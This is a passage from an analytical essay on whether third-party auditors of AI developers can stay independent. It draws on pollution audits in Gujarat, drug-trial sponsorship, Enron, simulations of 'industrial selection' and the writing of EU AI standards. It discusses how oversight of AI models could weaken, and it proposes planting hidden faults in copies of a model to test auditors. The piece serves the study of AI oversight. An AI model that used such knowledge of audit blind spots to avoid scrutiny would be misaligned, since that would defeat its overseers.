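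Harvard Business School's summary attributes the result to the change in who chose and paid the auditors. That change may have mattered most, but the experiment can't show it. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing numbers, or taken a bribe from the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still have attracted customers. A randomly assigned auditor on the old fee could not have afforded to do the work. The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't show that a central fund for AI auditors would work on its own, because the Gujarat auditors also knew someone might check their readings.

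The Gujarat experiment also supports the formula better than it supports moral seduction. An auditor who reported a reading without taking it can hardly have believed it, and many of these auditors began reporting truthfully soon after it became financially worthwhile. Auditors like these respond to p and L. The experiment provides much less evidence about conscientious auditors who take every measurement and then interpret the doubtful ones generously.

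### Drugs, factories and bonds

Medical research offers better evidence on whether payment affects the findings of people who follow the rules. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined the results of 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, so if half of the other studies of a product found that it worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

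Part of this difference may be innocent, since companies have good reason to spend money on the products most likely to succeed. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less well with their own results, which is harder to excuse. The sponsored studies generally did no worse on the usual checks of method, and they were better at hiding from participants and researchers who had received which treatment, so a reader who relied on those checks would have missed the difference. The same could happen with an AI audit if the developer influenced the auditor's choice of tests and the auditor then ran them impeccably.

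Big brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for problems such as child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported fewer at factories they had audited before. Familiarity may have made them lenient, although factories may also improve between visits. The study did not randomly assign who paid, and better factories may have been more willing to pay for their own audits. It is therefore weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but it covers far more factories.

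Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues mention two studies of how this affects ratings. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. This result fits the formula, since a larger R went with a larger gap. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. Both teams presumably had similar expertise available, so the pressure to win business is a plausible reason for the difference.

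### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen had about 2,300 audit clients, so it should have had far more to lose from a scandal than to gain from keeping any one of them. But its Houston office depended so heavily on the energy company Enron that the law professor John Coffee has described it as close to a one-client practice. Andersen's internal professional standards group made recommendations on Enron, but the firm's leaders overruled them. Enron then had to reduce its reported profits by $650 million and went bankrupt. A court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm had collapsed by the time the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which largely ended the self-regulation of American auditors and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for them, inspect their work and punish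 violations. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of the company's board of directors now chooses them.

### Evidence that auditors resist pressure

Payment by the client does not always corrupt auditors as badly as it did in Gujarat, or company accounts would be nearly useless. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) conclude that American auditors' opinions are highly accurate and that serious misstatements seem to be getting rarer. They estimate that the losses around the disclosure of serious errors come to about 0.025% of the market's average value in a year. PCAOB inspectors, by contrast, reported deficiencies in 46% of the audits they inspected, a rate the board's chair called "unacceptably high".

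The two findings are compatible, because an auditor can do poor work on accounts that happen to be right. Like the fake HIV test, a lax auditor will seldom be wrong if few companies misstate their accounts. Researchers also can't count misstatements that nobody has found. Still, investors have strong reasons to look for errors, so if auditors routinely approved false accounts, more of those accounts would probably have been discovered by now.

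Other research contradicts a simple reading of the formula. Studies summarised by Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) suggest that auditors are more cautious with clients that are large for the office handling them. R is greatest for those clients, so we would expect auditors to be more lenient with them. Perhaps large clients also attract more lawsuits and press attention when they fail, which would raise p and L. The evidence on consulting fees is also divided. Moore and colleagues cite three studies suggesting that high fees biased auditors, and six from the other side of a continuing dispute.

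Reputation is the usual explanation for auditors' restraint. In some countries, investors have virtually no way to make a negligent auditor pay damages, and Rothenberg points to research suggesting that auditors there do good work mainly to protect their reputations. Some studies found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell as the scandal grew, as one would expect if investors valued Andersen's reputation, though changes in oil prices may have contributed.

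Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez are less confident in reputation. They list scandals at clients of each of the four largest accounting firms, including Carillion in Britain, Toshiba in Japan and Satyam in India, and observe that the scandals did not cost these firms large numbers of clients. They also doubt that loss of reputation alone has ever put a large auditor out of business. Andersen was also criminally convicted, and Laventhol & Horwath, which failed earlier, had to pay damages. So reputation probably works best when courts or regulators can also penalize auditors.

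Reputation can also give auditors a reason to be lenient. An auditor in Gujarat could win business by becoming known for leniency, because the plants chose their auditors and few outsiders read the reports. Even so, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence there that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

Changing auditors regularly is a popular remedy with mixed results. An auditor that must leave next year has little future business to protect, and its successor may find what it overlooked. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez cite a study in which companies corrected more past errors after a new partner took over the audit. Moore and colleagues cite research in which audit quality declined the longer an auditor worked for a client. But a new auditor doesn't know the company and may miss things its predecessor would have caught. American law requires the partner in charge to change every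 five years but allows the accounting firm to stay. The European Union requires a change of firm after ten years. Gujarat already required a new audit firm after three years, but auditors there still filed false reports. Rotation did little there, perhaps because a lenient auditor who had to leave one plant could go to the next.

### What carries over to AI

AI auditors differ most from other auditors in p, the chance that a faulty audit is exposed. The engineers in Gujarat could sample the same chimney days after the auditor and compare the reading with a legal limit. False accounts take longer to expose, but a company that has invented profits will often run out of cash. A dangerous ability that an AI auditor missed may never cause visible harm. Even if it does, investigators may blame the user, a failed safeguard or a later version of the model, and never look at the audit.

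Suppose an AI auditor would lose an average of $400,000 by being honest, like the accounting firm with 20 equal clients, and a softened report had a one in 1,000 chance of being exposed. Honesty would pay only if exposure cost the auditor more than $400 million, which is more than most AI auditors are worth.

In one way, a model should be easier to recheck than a factory, whose emissions vary from day to day. A stored copy of a model doesn't change, so another team could repeat an auditor's tests on the same system, though it would need the developer's permission if the model was private. Repeating the tests would mainly catch careless or dishonest auditors. If the test was too weak to detect the danger, the second team would miss it too.

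L is also uncertain for AI auditors. Accounting firms can lose clients after a scandal because companies need investors, and investors stop trusting accounts those firms have signed. An AI developer needs a credible auditor only to the extent that its customers, its investors or governments care whether the auditor is credible. There are also too few frontier developers for an AI auditor to spread its risk across thousands of clients. If Accenture's specialist unit came to rely on two or three of them, its managers would be in much the same position as Andersen's partners in Houston.

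Auditors such as METR take no fee, which removes the most obvious part of R, but access replaces money in the formula. An auditor that values its work will be reluctant to lose access, and idealism may make it more reluctant. The developer can also withdraw access more quietly than a US-listed company can dismiss its auditor, because the listed company must disclose the departure and describe any disagreements with the auditor.

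A nonprofit auditor also has to keep its donors. If they give because they fear AI, an alarming report may bring in more money than a reassuring one, which gives the auditor a reason to exaggerate the risks. This might partly offset the pressure from developers, but the two pressures would rarely be equally strong, and readers could not easily tell which had influenced a report more.

Unconscious bias doesn't depend on a fee either. METR has sometimes reviewed risk reports that Anthropic had already written. By the reasoning of Moore and colleagues, this is riskier than writing an assessment from scratch, because people more readily accept a slanted conclusion when someone else has drafted it. METR's reviewers may have resisted this bias, but they would have trouble telling if they hadn't.

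Developers also give auditors access, which is harder to replace than money. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in American industries such as finance, health care and transport, and found that all of them had some way to give auditors the confidential information they needed. It contrasted this with AI, where outsiders struggled to get access. In Gujarat, a plant that didn't submit an audit risked closure or the loss of its electricity, so the researchers could take over the choice and payment of auditors without having to persuade each plant to let the auditors in. A similar fund could pay AI auditors in the developers' place, but developers would still decide what the auditors saw unless the law gave auditors a right of entry.

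## How can standards drift when every auditor is honest?

AI auditors could go wrong without breaking any rule. If the customary way of testing models slowly became more lenient, auditors who followed it carefully would miss more dangers than their predecessors did. The Gujarat auditors, by contrast, broke a rule when they invented readings, and engineers with their own instruments could catch them.

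A shift like this weakens every audit, because readers who can't judge individual auditors rely on the standards auditors share. It is also hard to notice. Wilholt says critics can expose a biased researcher by comparing the work with the field's conventions. Once most auditors have become lenient, that comparison no longer exposes lenient audits and makes strict ones look eccentric. Strict auditors may also go along with the change. Wilholt observes that researchers must act as if they endorsed the value judgements in their community's standards, whether or not they do.

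He also thinks people can cautiously rely on a community whose balance of errors they dislike, as long as that balance is predictable. Unannounced drift takes away that option too, because someone who had learned what a clean report meant in 2026 would misread one from 2031.

### Heart drugs and sincere cardiologists

Holman and Bruner (2017) describe a similar case from cardiology in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. In 1979 Bernard Lown, a Harvard professor, proposed that doctors might prevent heart attacks by suppressing arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. But he warned that the drugs in common use sometimes made arrhythmias worse, and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether those patients died.

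Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic about the drugs and judged them by whether they suppressed arrhythmias. Measuring suppression took days or weeks, while measuring survival took years and cost far more. Cardiologists had not yet settled which method was right, so both positions were respectable.

Drug companies preferred to fund the quicker method. When they organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Cardiologists with other views attended but did not present. When Winkle later noticed potentially deadly side effects and began to study the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who still favoured the drugs kept their funding, published many papers, and went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels.

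By the mid-1980s, even researchers without industry money were judging drugs by whether they suppressed arrhythmias, and one such team studied the drug moricizine this way. Then a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, counted deaths and found that drugs of this kind greatly increased a patient's chance of dying. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a report on the trial and its sequel, researchers stopped the sequel early, partly because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

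Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he worked with the companies. They didn't need to change his mind, because they could choose him for what he already thought. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. The moricizine study is the most worrying part for AI auditors, because it suggests that refusing a company's money gives little protection against methods that the money has made standard.

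### How the model works

A historical case can't rule out that funding unconsciously swayed the cardiologists. Holman and Bruner therefore simulated a community of researchers whom funding could not sway, because the program gave it no effect on their beliefs or methods. The simulation has 20 researchers and runs in rounds:

1. Each researcher tests whichever option she believes is better, the drug or no treatment, and updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. Patients actually recover 50% of the time without treatment and 45% of the time with the drug.
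2. Researchers measure success in slightly different ways, so the drug looks better than it is under some methods and worse under others.
3. A company gives extra resources to anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. These researchers can then run more trials, which gives them more influence on their colleagues.
4. Now and then a researcher leaves and a newcomer takes her place. The newcomer copies an existing researcher's method, and is more likely to copy someone who runs many trials.

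Even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the chance further. The company had no effect when everyone used the same method, because it had no methods to choose between. Differences in method did some harm even without a company, since a group could drift towards a misleading method by chance.

Holman and Bruner also added an independent funder, like a national science foundation. When this funder supported the most productive researchers, it made matters worse, because many of them owed their productivity to the company. The funder helped a good deal when it ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. A donor that funded the AI auditors with the longest lists of published evaluations could make the same mistake, since developers decide who gets to evaluate their unreleased models.

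Industrial selection requires researchers who use different methods, a system that rewards productive researchers, and a company that can choose whom to support. AI auditing meets all three conditions, because its methods are unsettled, auditors build their reputations on work that requires access, and developers choose whom to invite. However, nobody has shown that developers prefer lenient auditors.

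### A calculation with renewals

Suppose developers slightly favor lenient auditors. Of 100 auditors, 50 are strict and miss 10% of dangerous models, while the other 50 are lenient and miss 40%. Each year developers renew their agreements with 70% of the strict auditors and 90% of the lenient ones. The other auditors leave the field and are replaced by newcomers, who learn their methods from the auditors who remain.

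After one year, 35 strict and 45 lenient auditors remain. The 20 newcomers copy that mix, so about 9 become strict and 11 lenient. The field now has roughly 44 strict auditors and 56 lenient ones. Each year multiplies the ratio of lenient to strict auditors by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so after *t* years:

lenient share = (9/7)^t / (1 + (9/7)^t)

The other columns of the table are based on the same assumptions as before: one model in five is dangerous, and every auditor does the same amount of work.

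| Year | Lenient auditors | Dangerous models missed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 86% |
| 1 | 56% | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 78% | 33% | 89% |
| 10 | 93% | 38% | 90% |

No auditor in this example changes a method or a belief, yet the auditors end up missing 50% more dangerous models than before. Someone who tracked only accuracy would think the field had improved, because lenient auditors raise far fewer false alarms and so are right more often.

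The result depends heavily on the gap between the renewal rates. If developers renewed 88% of strict auditors and 90% of lenient ones, the lenient share would reach only 56% after ten years. The real field has far fewer than 100 auditors, so chance would matter more, and a single lost agreement could noticeably change the balance. An auditor like METR, which is funded by donations, would survive the loss of an agreement, though it would probably publish less about private models and train fewer people to evaluate them.

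If developers renewed strict and lenient auditors at equal rates, the drift would stop, but the existing mix would remain. Training newcomers in strict methods would make more difference. If half of each year's newcomers learned these methods, regardless of which auditors had survived, the lenient share would level off at 75%. If all of them did, it would fall from 50% to about 17% in ten years, even though developers still favoured lenient auditors. A strict standard that bound all auditors would work faster, because developers would have no lenient ones to choose.

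Rules on conflicts of interest would do much less to prevent this drift. Holman and Bruner discuss guidance for researchers to seek varied funding, protect whistleblowers and keep their freedom to publish, and conclude that even perfect compliance would not prevent industrial selection. The auditors in the example could all complete the AEF-1 checklist truthfully every year, and standards could still drift.

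### Skewed results and selective quotation

Two related models describe influences that are easier to detect. In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (2015), Holman and Bruner examined a company that promotes its drug whatever the evidence. Their example is DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. By 1954, four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked. American doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year through the 1960s, which Holman and Bruner attribute largely to drug companies' marketing.

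In this model, the company overstates its results by a fixed amount. If doctors must give every source equal weight, they never settle permanently on the better drug. They do much better if they learn to discount a source whose results keep clashing with what they believe. In one version, this raised the share of doctors prescribing the better drug from almost zero to 80%. Larger exaggerations were easier to spot, so the company gained most from subtle ones. Some doctors kept listening to the company because it had already shaped their expectations.

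Discounting outliers is a poor defence against industrial selection. The favoured researchers report their results honestly, and as their method spreads, the strict researchers' results become the outliers.

A company can also mislead people without influencing research at all. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled policy makers who hear from some scientists directly and also from a propagandist, who passes on only those genuine results that happen to favour the wrong conclusion. On average, a policy maker's confidence in the truth changes each round as follows:

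new confidence = old confidence × effect of scientists × effect of propagandist

The scientists' effect is greater than 1 and the propagandist's is less than 1, so the outcome depends on which is stronger. In many simulations, the scientists agreed on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. The propagandist did best when scientists ran many small studies, since small studies are more likely to give misleading results by chance. Reporters who gave equal space to both sides also slowed the policy makers' progress toward the truth, though they meant no harm.

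Selective quotation gets easier as an auditing community becomes more lenient. If ten auditors independently test a dangerous model and half of them are lenient, the ten will produce an average of 2.5 clean reports for the developer to quote. With the mix of auditors in year ten of the renewal example, the average rises to 3.8. Weatherall and colleagues point out this interaction in science generally.

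| | Skewed results | Selective sharing | Industrial selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Reports exaggerated results | Publicises genuine results that suit it | Supports researchers whose methods suit it |
| Whom this misleads | People who trust the company's data | Policy makers and the public | The researchers too |
| How to detect it | Compare the company's results with other people's | Read all the results | Check the usual method against real outcomes |

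### Seeing things as the developer does

Standards can also drift because auditors change their minds. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) discusses regulators who sincerely came to believe that what banks wanted was good for the public. In one case it describes, a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Under federal law, Citibank would then have to obey only the rules of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business because the rules there suited it. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

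Kwak attributes such sympathy to shared background, admiration and daily contact, all of which could plausibly affect AI auditors. An auditor assessing a training method may be talking to the person who invented it.

Kwak admits that cultural capture is hard to prove. When readers asked how he could show that it happens, he replied in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that he would "completely concede the identification problem". The regulator in the Citibank case, for example, could argue that sparing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper. A bad outcome doesn't prove capture either, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

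*Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviewed 39 studies and drew up 33 behavioural indicators to make the idea easier to measure. Its definition covers social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the companies they regulate, and that sideline other viewpoints. The second part is useful for assessing auditors. An auditor may agree with a developer because the developer is right, so it is more suspicious if the auditor stops taking outside critics seriously.

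Researchers could test for cultural capture in AI auditing by giving the same evidence to evaluators who had spent months inside a developer and to equally skilled evaluators who had not. If the embedded group consistently saw less danger, and could not point to relevant facts that the others had missed, cultural capture would be the likely explanation. No such comparison seems to have been published. The social ties that METR has disclosed show that the conditions for it are present, but not that these ties have affected anyone's judgement.

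### Testing what the developer will open

An auditor can be strict about every question it asks and still fail to ask important ones. In the 1950s, the American tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist who had shown convincingly that asbestos caused lung cancer. His work was sound and useful, but it also helped the industry point to other causes of the disease.

Social media companies have influenced researchers' questions by controlling the data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in which Meta gives four laboratories data on its teenage users but does not let them ask what content those users saw. Meta's own research had found that teenagers with body-image problems saw about three times as much content related to eating disorders as other teenagers did. The four laboratories could do flawless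 work and still be unable to find harm of that kind.

For another project, on the 2020 US election, Meta chose two academic leaders who already had ties to the company. They could pick colleagues only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta programme, and Meta had to approve the experimental designs. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Similar practices may have affected the wider field, since *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that research with industry ties was biased towards certain topics.

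Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, see the same danger in AI auditing. They write that developers largely control what gets assessed, who does it and how people interpret the results. They also object that auditors concentrate on catastrophic risks and on the models themselves, and neglect everyday uses such as screening job applicants. All four work for organisations that might carry out this broader testing, so they have an interest in the argument.

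The shared rules leave gaps as well. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that AEF-1 does not require access to a developer's code, its development process or the people who build its systems. They want auditors to question staff about work that AI has done for them, to see whether any human still understands it, but an auditor could comply fully with AEF-1 without doing this.

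It is less clear that developers caused this narrowness. Several auditors were founded by people who already cared most about catastrophic risks. The agenda has also widened in some ways so far, because the embedding agreements of autumn 2026 let auditors examine training and internal monitoring, which earlier auditors rarely saw. Better evidence of narrowing would be a list of questions that auditors considered important, showing which ones they dropped after a developer refused access. Transluce has promised to publish the requests that OpenAI declines, which should provide a little of this evidence. Auditors could also list the requests they decided not to make, which would be harder to do honestly but perhaps more revealing.

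### Thresholds that move

The last way standards can drift is that auditors keep demanding more evidence before they raise an alarm. Suppose auditors agree that a model is dangerous if it completes half of a set of hacking tasks. A model reaches 50%, but the auditors then realise that real companies have better defences than the test did. They write harder tasks, on which the same model scores 20%. Two years later a new model reaches 50% on those, and somebody finds another reasonable ground for doubt. Even if every revision is correct, the auditors might never raise the alarm.

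Meta's research contains a small example of uneven standards, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. One study of the company's benefits to well-being accepted findings that chance would produce up to 10% of the time. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 election adjusted their results strictly for the number of tests run. One of them found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform. Chance would produce a result that large about 1.5% of the time, but the adjustment raised the figure to 7.6%, above the usual 5% limit, so the researchers did not count it as an effect. It would have counted under the well-being study's rule. Adjusting for many tests is good practice, so the problem is mainly that the well-being study, which stood to make the company look good, did not apply the same strict rule.

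To show this drift in AI auditing, one would need a threshold that auditors wrote down in advance, a model that crossed it, and a decision to ask for more evidence. The case for drift would be stronger if the auditors had not become equally demanding about reassuring results. Such cases are hard to find, partly because there are few written thresholds to check. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how far AI has automated their research, but neither has said what figure would make it slow down. In a survey they cite, researchers doubted that anyone could define a useful limit for this risk. One worried that a more concrete limit would have less to do with the danger itself. That worry is fair, but without a written limit nobody can tell later whether the standard has changed.

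Auditors must sometimes replace tests that have become too easy, as METR's trouble with Claude Mythos 5 showed. Replacing a test is suspicious only if the auditors also forget what they once said a high score would mean.

### Why drift might not happen

Developers may renew agreements with auditors because the auditors are good at their work. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a study in which academics with industry funding published more than others and could take on more novel topics. The same could be true of auditors who get the best access. But leniency can look like skill. When it does, a developer that sincerely wanted the more accurate auditor would choose the more lenient one, and so would start the drift without wanting lenient audits.

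Developers may also want credible critics. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave METR more access after it reported flaws in their monitoring. If developers renewed 90% of strict auditors and 70% of lenient ones, strict auditors would eventually dominate instead. This could happen where developers want to know their weaknesses. It is less likely where they mainly want to reassure other people, because a clean report from B would do that just as well.

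Cardiology eventually corrected its error, and many industry-funded researchers deserve credit for their leading roles in the trial that showed the drugs were harmful. But they could correct it because someone paid for a large trial that measured deaths, an outcome no one could interpret generously.

The hardest objection to answer is that standards in a young science should change. Winkle changed his when he noticed the side effects. An auditor who used the same tests in 2030 as in 2026 would be negligent, and critics who treated every change as a sign of capture would only discourage improvement.

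### Telling learning from drift

One way to tell the difference is to apply the old and new standards to the same set of models, some of which have a known danger. Researchers could create these by training a dangerous ability or a hidden fault into copies of an existing model. The auditors should not know which copies are dangerous, and the developer should not choose them. For example, the old standard might catch 90% of the dangerous copies and wrongly flag 20% of the safe ones.

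| The new standard | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Catches 90% and wrongly flags 10% | Learning: fewer false alarms and no more missed dangers |
| Catches 60% and wrongly flags 2% | A different balance of errors, which someone needs to justify |
| Catches 60% and wrongly flags 20% | A worse standard |

A small test can detect a big change. With 20 dangerous copies, a standard that catches 90% of dangers on average would catch at least 16 of them about 96% of the time, while a standard that catches 60% would do so only about 5% of the time.

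The middle row is difficult to judge because people can honestly prefer either balance, so it helps to look at the history of the change. Auditors have a good defence if they announced the new standard, gave their reasons and adopted it before they knew which models would benefit. Their defence would be weaker if they had made eight such changes and all eight favoured developers. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all eight would favour developers by chance only once in 256 times.

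It also helps to follow individual auditors over time. In the renewal example, the average standard falls although no auditor's own standard changes, which indicates selection. If the same people have changed their methods, selection is not the explanation, and they have either learned something or come to share the developers' outlook. The comparison on known models can help to show which, since auditors who have learned something should be better at finding dangers, or at least no worse.

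The heart trial measured deaths, the outcome that patients and doctors cared about, but this test uses deliberately trained faults as a substitute for the dangers that might arise in a real model. Auditors could become very good at finding planted faults and still miss natural ones, much as cardiologists became good at suppressing arrhythmias without reducing deaths. The test set would need regular additions from real incidents, and developers hold the records of many of those incidents.

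## Who writes the standards, and can the writing be captured?

Written standards are less likely than customs to change by accident, but the people with the most expertise and time to write them often work for the companies that the standards will affect. If those companies control the drafting, an auditor can follow every rule and still serve the companies' interests.

### How committees make a standard

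Private committees write most technical standards. In Europe, many of these committees belong to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. A company, university or charity joins its national body, usually for a fee, and asks to take part. The national body nominates experts to a European committee, whose working groups write the draft. Employers generally pay for their experts' time, so a company can assign someone to the work for years, while a charity may struggle to send anyone.

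The working groups decide by consensus, which standards bodies define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on important points from any important interest. The convenor, who runs the meetings, judges when the group has reached consensus. An expert who can't afford to attend regularly will have trouble sustaining opposition. After the working group finishes, the public can comment on the draft through the national bodies, which then vote on it.

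Following the finished standard is voluntary, but a law can give it legal force by referring to it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage risks and keep good data, and leaves many details to standards. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write these, reviews the results, and lists the acceptable ones in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following a listed standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way, so most prefer to follow it. The EU's Court of Justice treats listed standards as part of EU law.

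### Early information and convenient evidence

For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies to find out who gets their way in setting international standards for products and for financial accounts. Money and technical skill helped but were not enough. Successful companies also heard about proposals early, while the text was still easy to change, and had a national organisation that could present a single position on their behalf.

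European companies had the advantage in product standards because each country had one main standards body that kept them informed, while hundreds of American organisations competed with one another. In accounting, American companies had the advantage because the United States had a single strong standard-setter and Europe did not. American companies were rich in both cases, so wealth alone can't explain the difference. The advantage matters because a company whose existing practice becomes the standard has little to change, while its rivals may have to redesign their products.

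Experts on American AI policy described a similar advantage in 2024. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and 15 mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information. These figures show which channels worried the experts but don't measure how much any channel changed policy, and the interviews predate the laws and embedding agreements of 2026. Agenda-setting is especially hard to detect in a finished standard because readers can't see which clauses were never proposed.

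Auditing can be distorted even if no company pushes for it. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that organisations reshape their work to make it easy to audit, and that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself. For example, an auditor might confirm that a university collects feedback on every course and has a committee to read it, without learning whether the students understood the material. Similarly, it is much easier to confirm that an AI developer has a policy on dangerous capabilities than to find out whether its model has them, so a standard based on such policies would mean less work for both the auditor and the developer.

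### The committee behind Europe's AI standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its standards for the AI Act cover high-risk uses, while a separate code of practice covers general-purpose models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. JTC 21 is still useful for understanding AI auditing because researchers have tried to count who sits on it.

The committee doesn't publish a list of its members, and its code of conduct restricts members from revealing one another's identities. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources for *Bias baked in* (2025) and identified 143 people apparently involved.

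| Whom they represented | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Of the 143 people, 55% came from corporations and consultancies, including four each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei. A multinational can also join the national body of every European country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made very similar points in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although the head of a delegation must present the position its national body has agreed.

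The European Commission's first answer, in January 2025, was that industry supplied most of the participants and that highly technical standards needed its input. But in February 2026, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. A trade union representative led the task group that ran the questionnaire, so this was not simply industry's own count.

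Both counts could be roughly right. If the questionnaire counted consultants as independents, for instance, most of the 143 people in the table would fall outside industry. The campaigners' list was also incomplete, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 experts, the share from corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 missing from the list were. The committee could resolve the discrepancy by publishing its members' employers and the consultants' clients.

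Corporate Europe Observatory asked for roughly this in its complaint to the Ombudsman, and proposed applying the rules that govern the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that those rules bar experts with conflicts of interest, which would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rules, but the committee could disclose employers without excluding anyone. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration on 25 November. She also found that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make the process more transparent.

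A majority of seats doesn't show that industry got the standards it wanted. The clearest evidence of whether it did concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An expert on both committees said that large technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use it for the AI Act's rules on quality management. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard was also JTC 21's editor for this work. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, said that drafting often begins with an empty page, and "those who already have a policy can set the frame".

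In this case the push failed. The Commission concluded that the standard was unsuitable, partly because it dealt with risks to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 went through the text line by line and kept only what fitted. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay.

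The committee's replacement, EN 18286, gained legal force in the autumn. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its listing on 19 October. It is the first harmonised standard for managing the quality of high-risk AI systems. Power would probably not have been surprised that a standard on procedures came early. The Commission had wanted all the AI standards in 2025, and their lateness was one of its main reasons for proposing to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, which now begin in December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

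Small companies and charities have some influence. An organisation representing small businesses runs the working group on risk and quality management, and trade unions and consumer groups receive EU money to take part. The trade unions' confederation has no vote, and the roughly €366,000 a year it gets for all its standards work would pay for only a few specialists. Small companies also have reason to complain about the imbalance. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) warn that standards could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of a German AI industry association.

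Karen Yeung and a colleague propose taking the most contested standards away from such committees. Under their proposal, described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the Commission would instead oversee the writing of "common specifications", which the AI Act already allows as a fallback. This would make a public body answerable for choices such as how much bias is acceptable, but the Commission would still need technical advice, and much of the expertise is in industry.

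### Auditors writing their own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum has a different potential weakness, which is that evaluators helped write its standard, AEF-1, and its open letter. These mostly set conditions that developers and evaluators must meet for an evaluation to count as independent. But evaluators know from experience which files a developer is likely to withhold and how a vague confidentiality clause can stop them from publishing, and a committee of outsiders might not have thought to ask about either.

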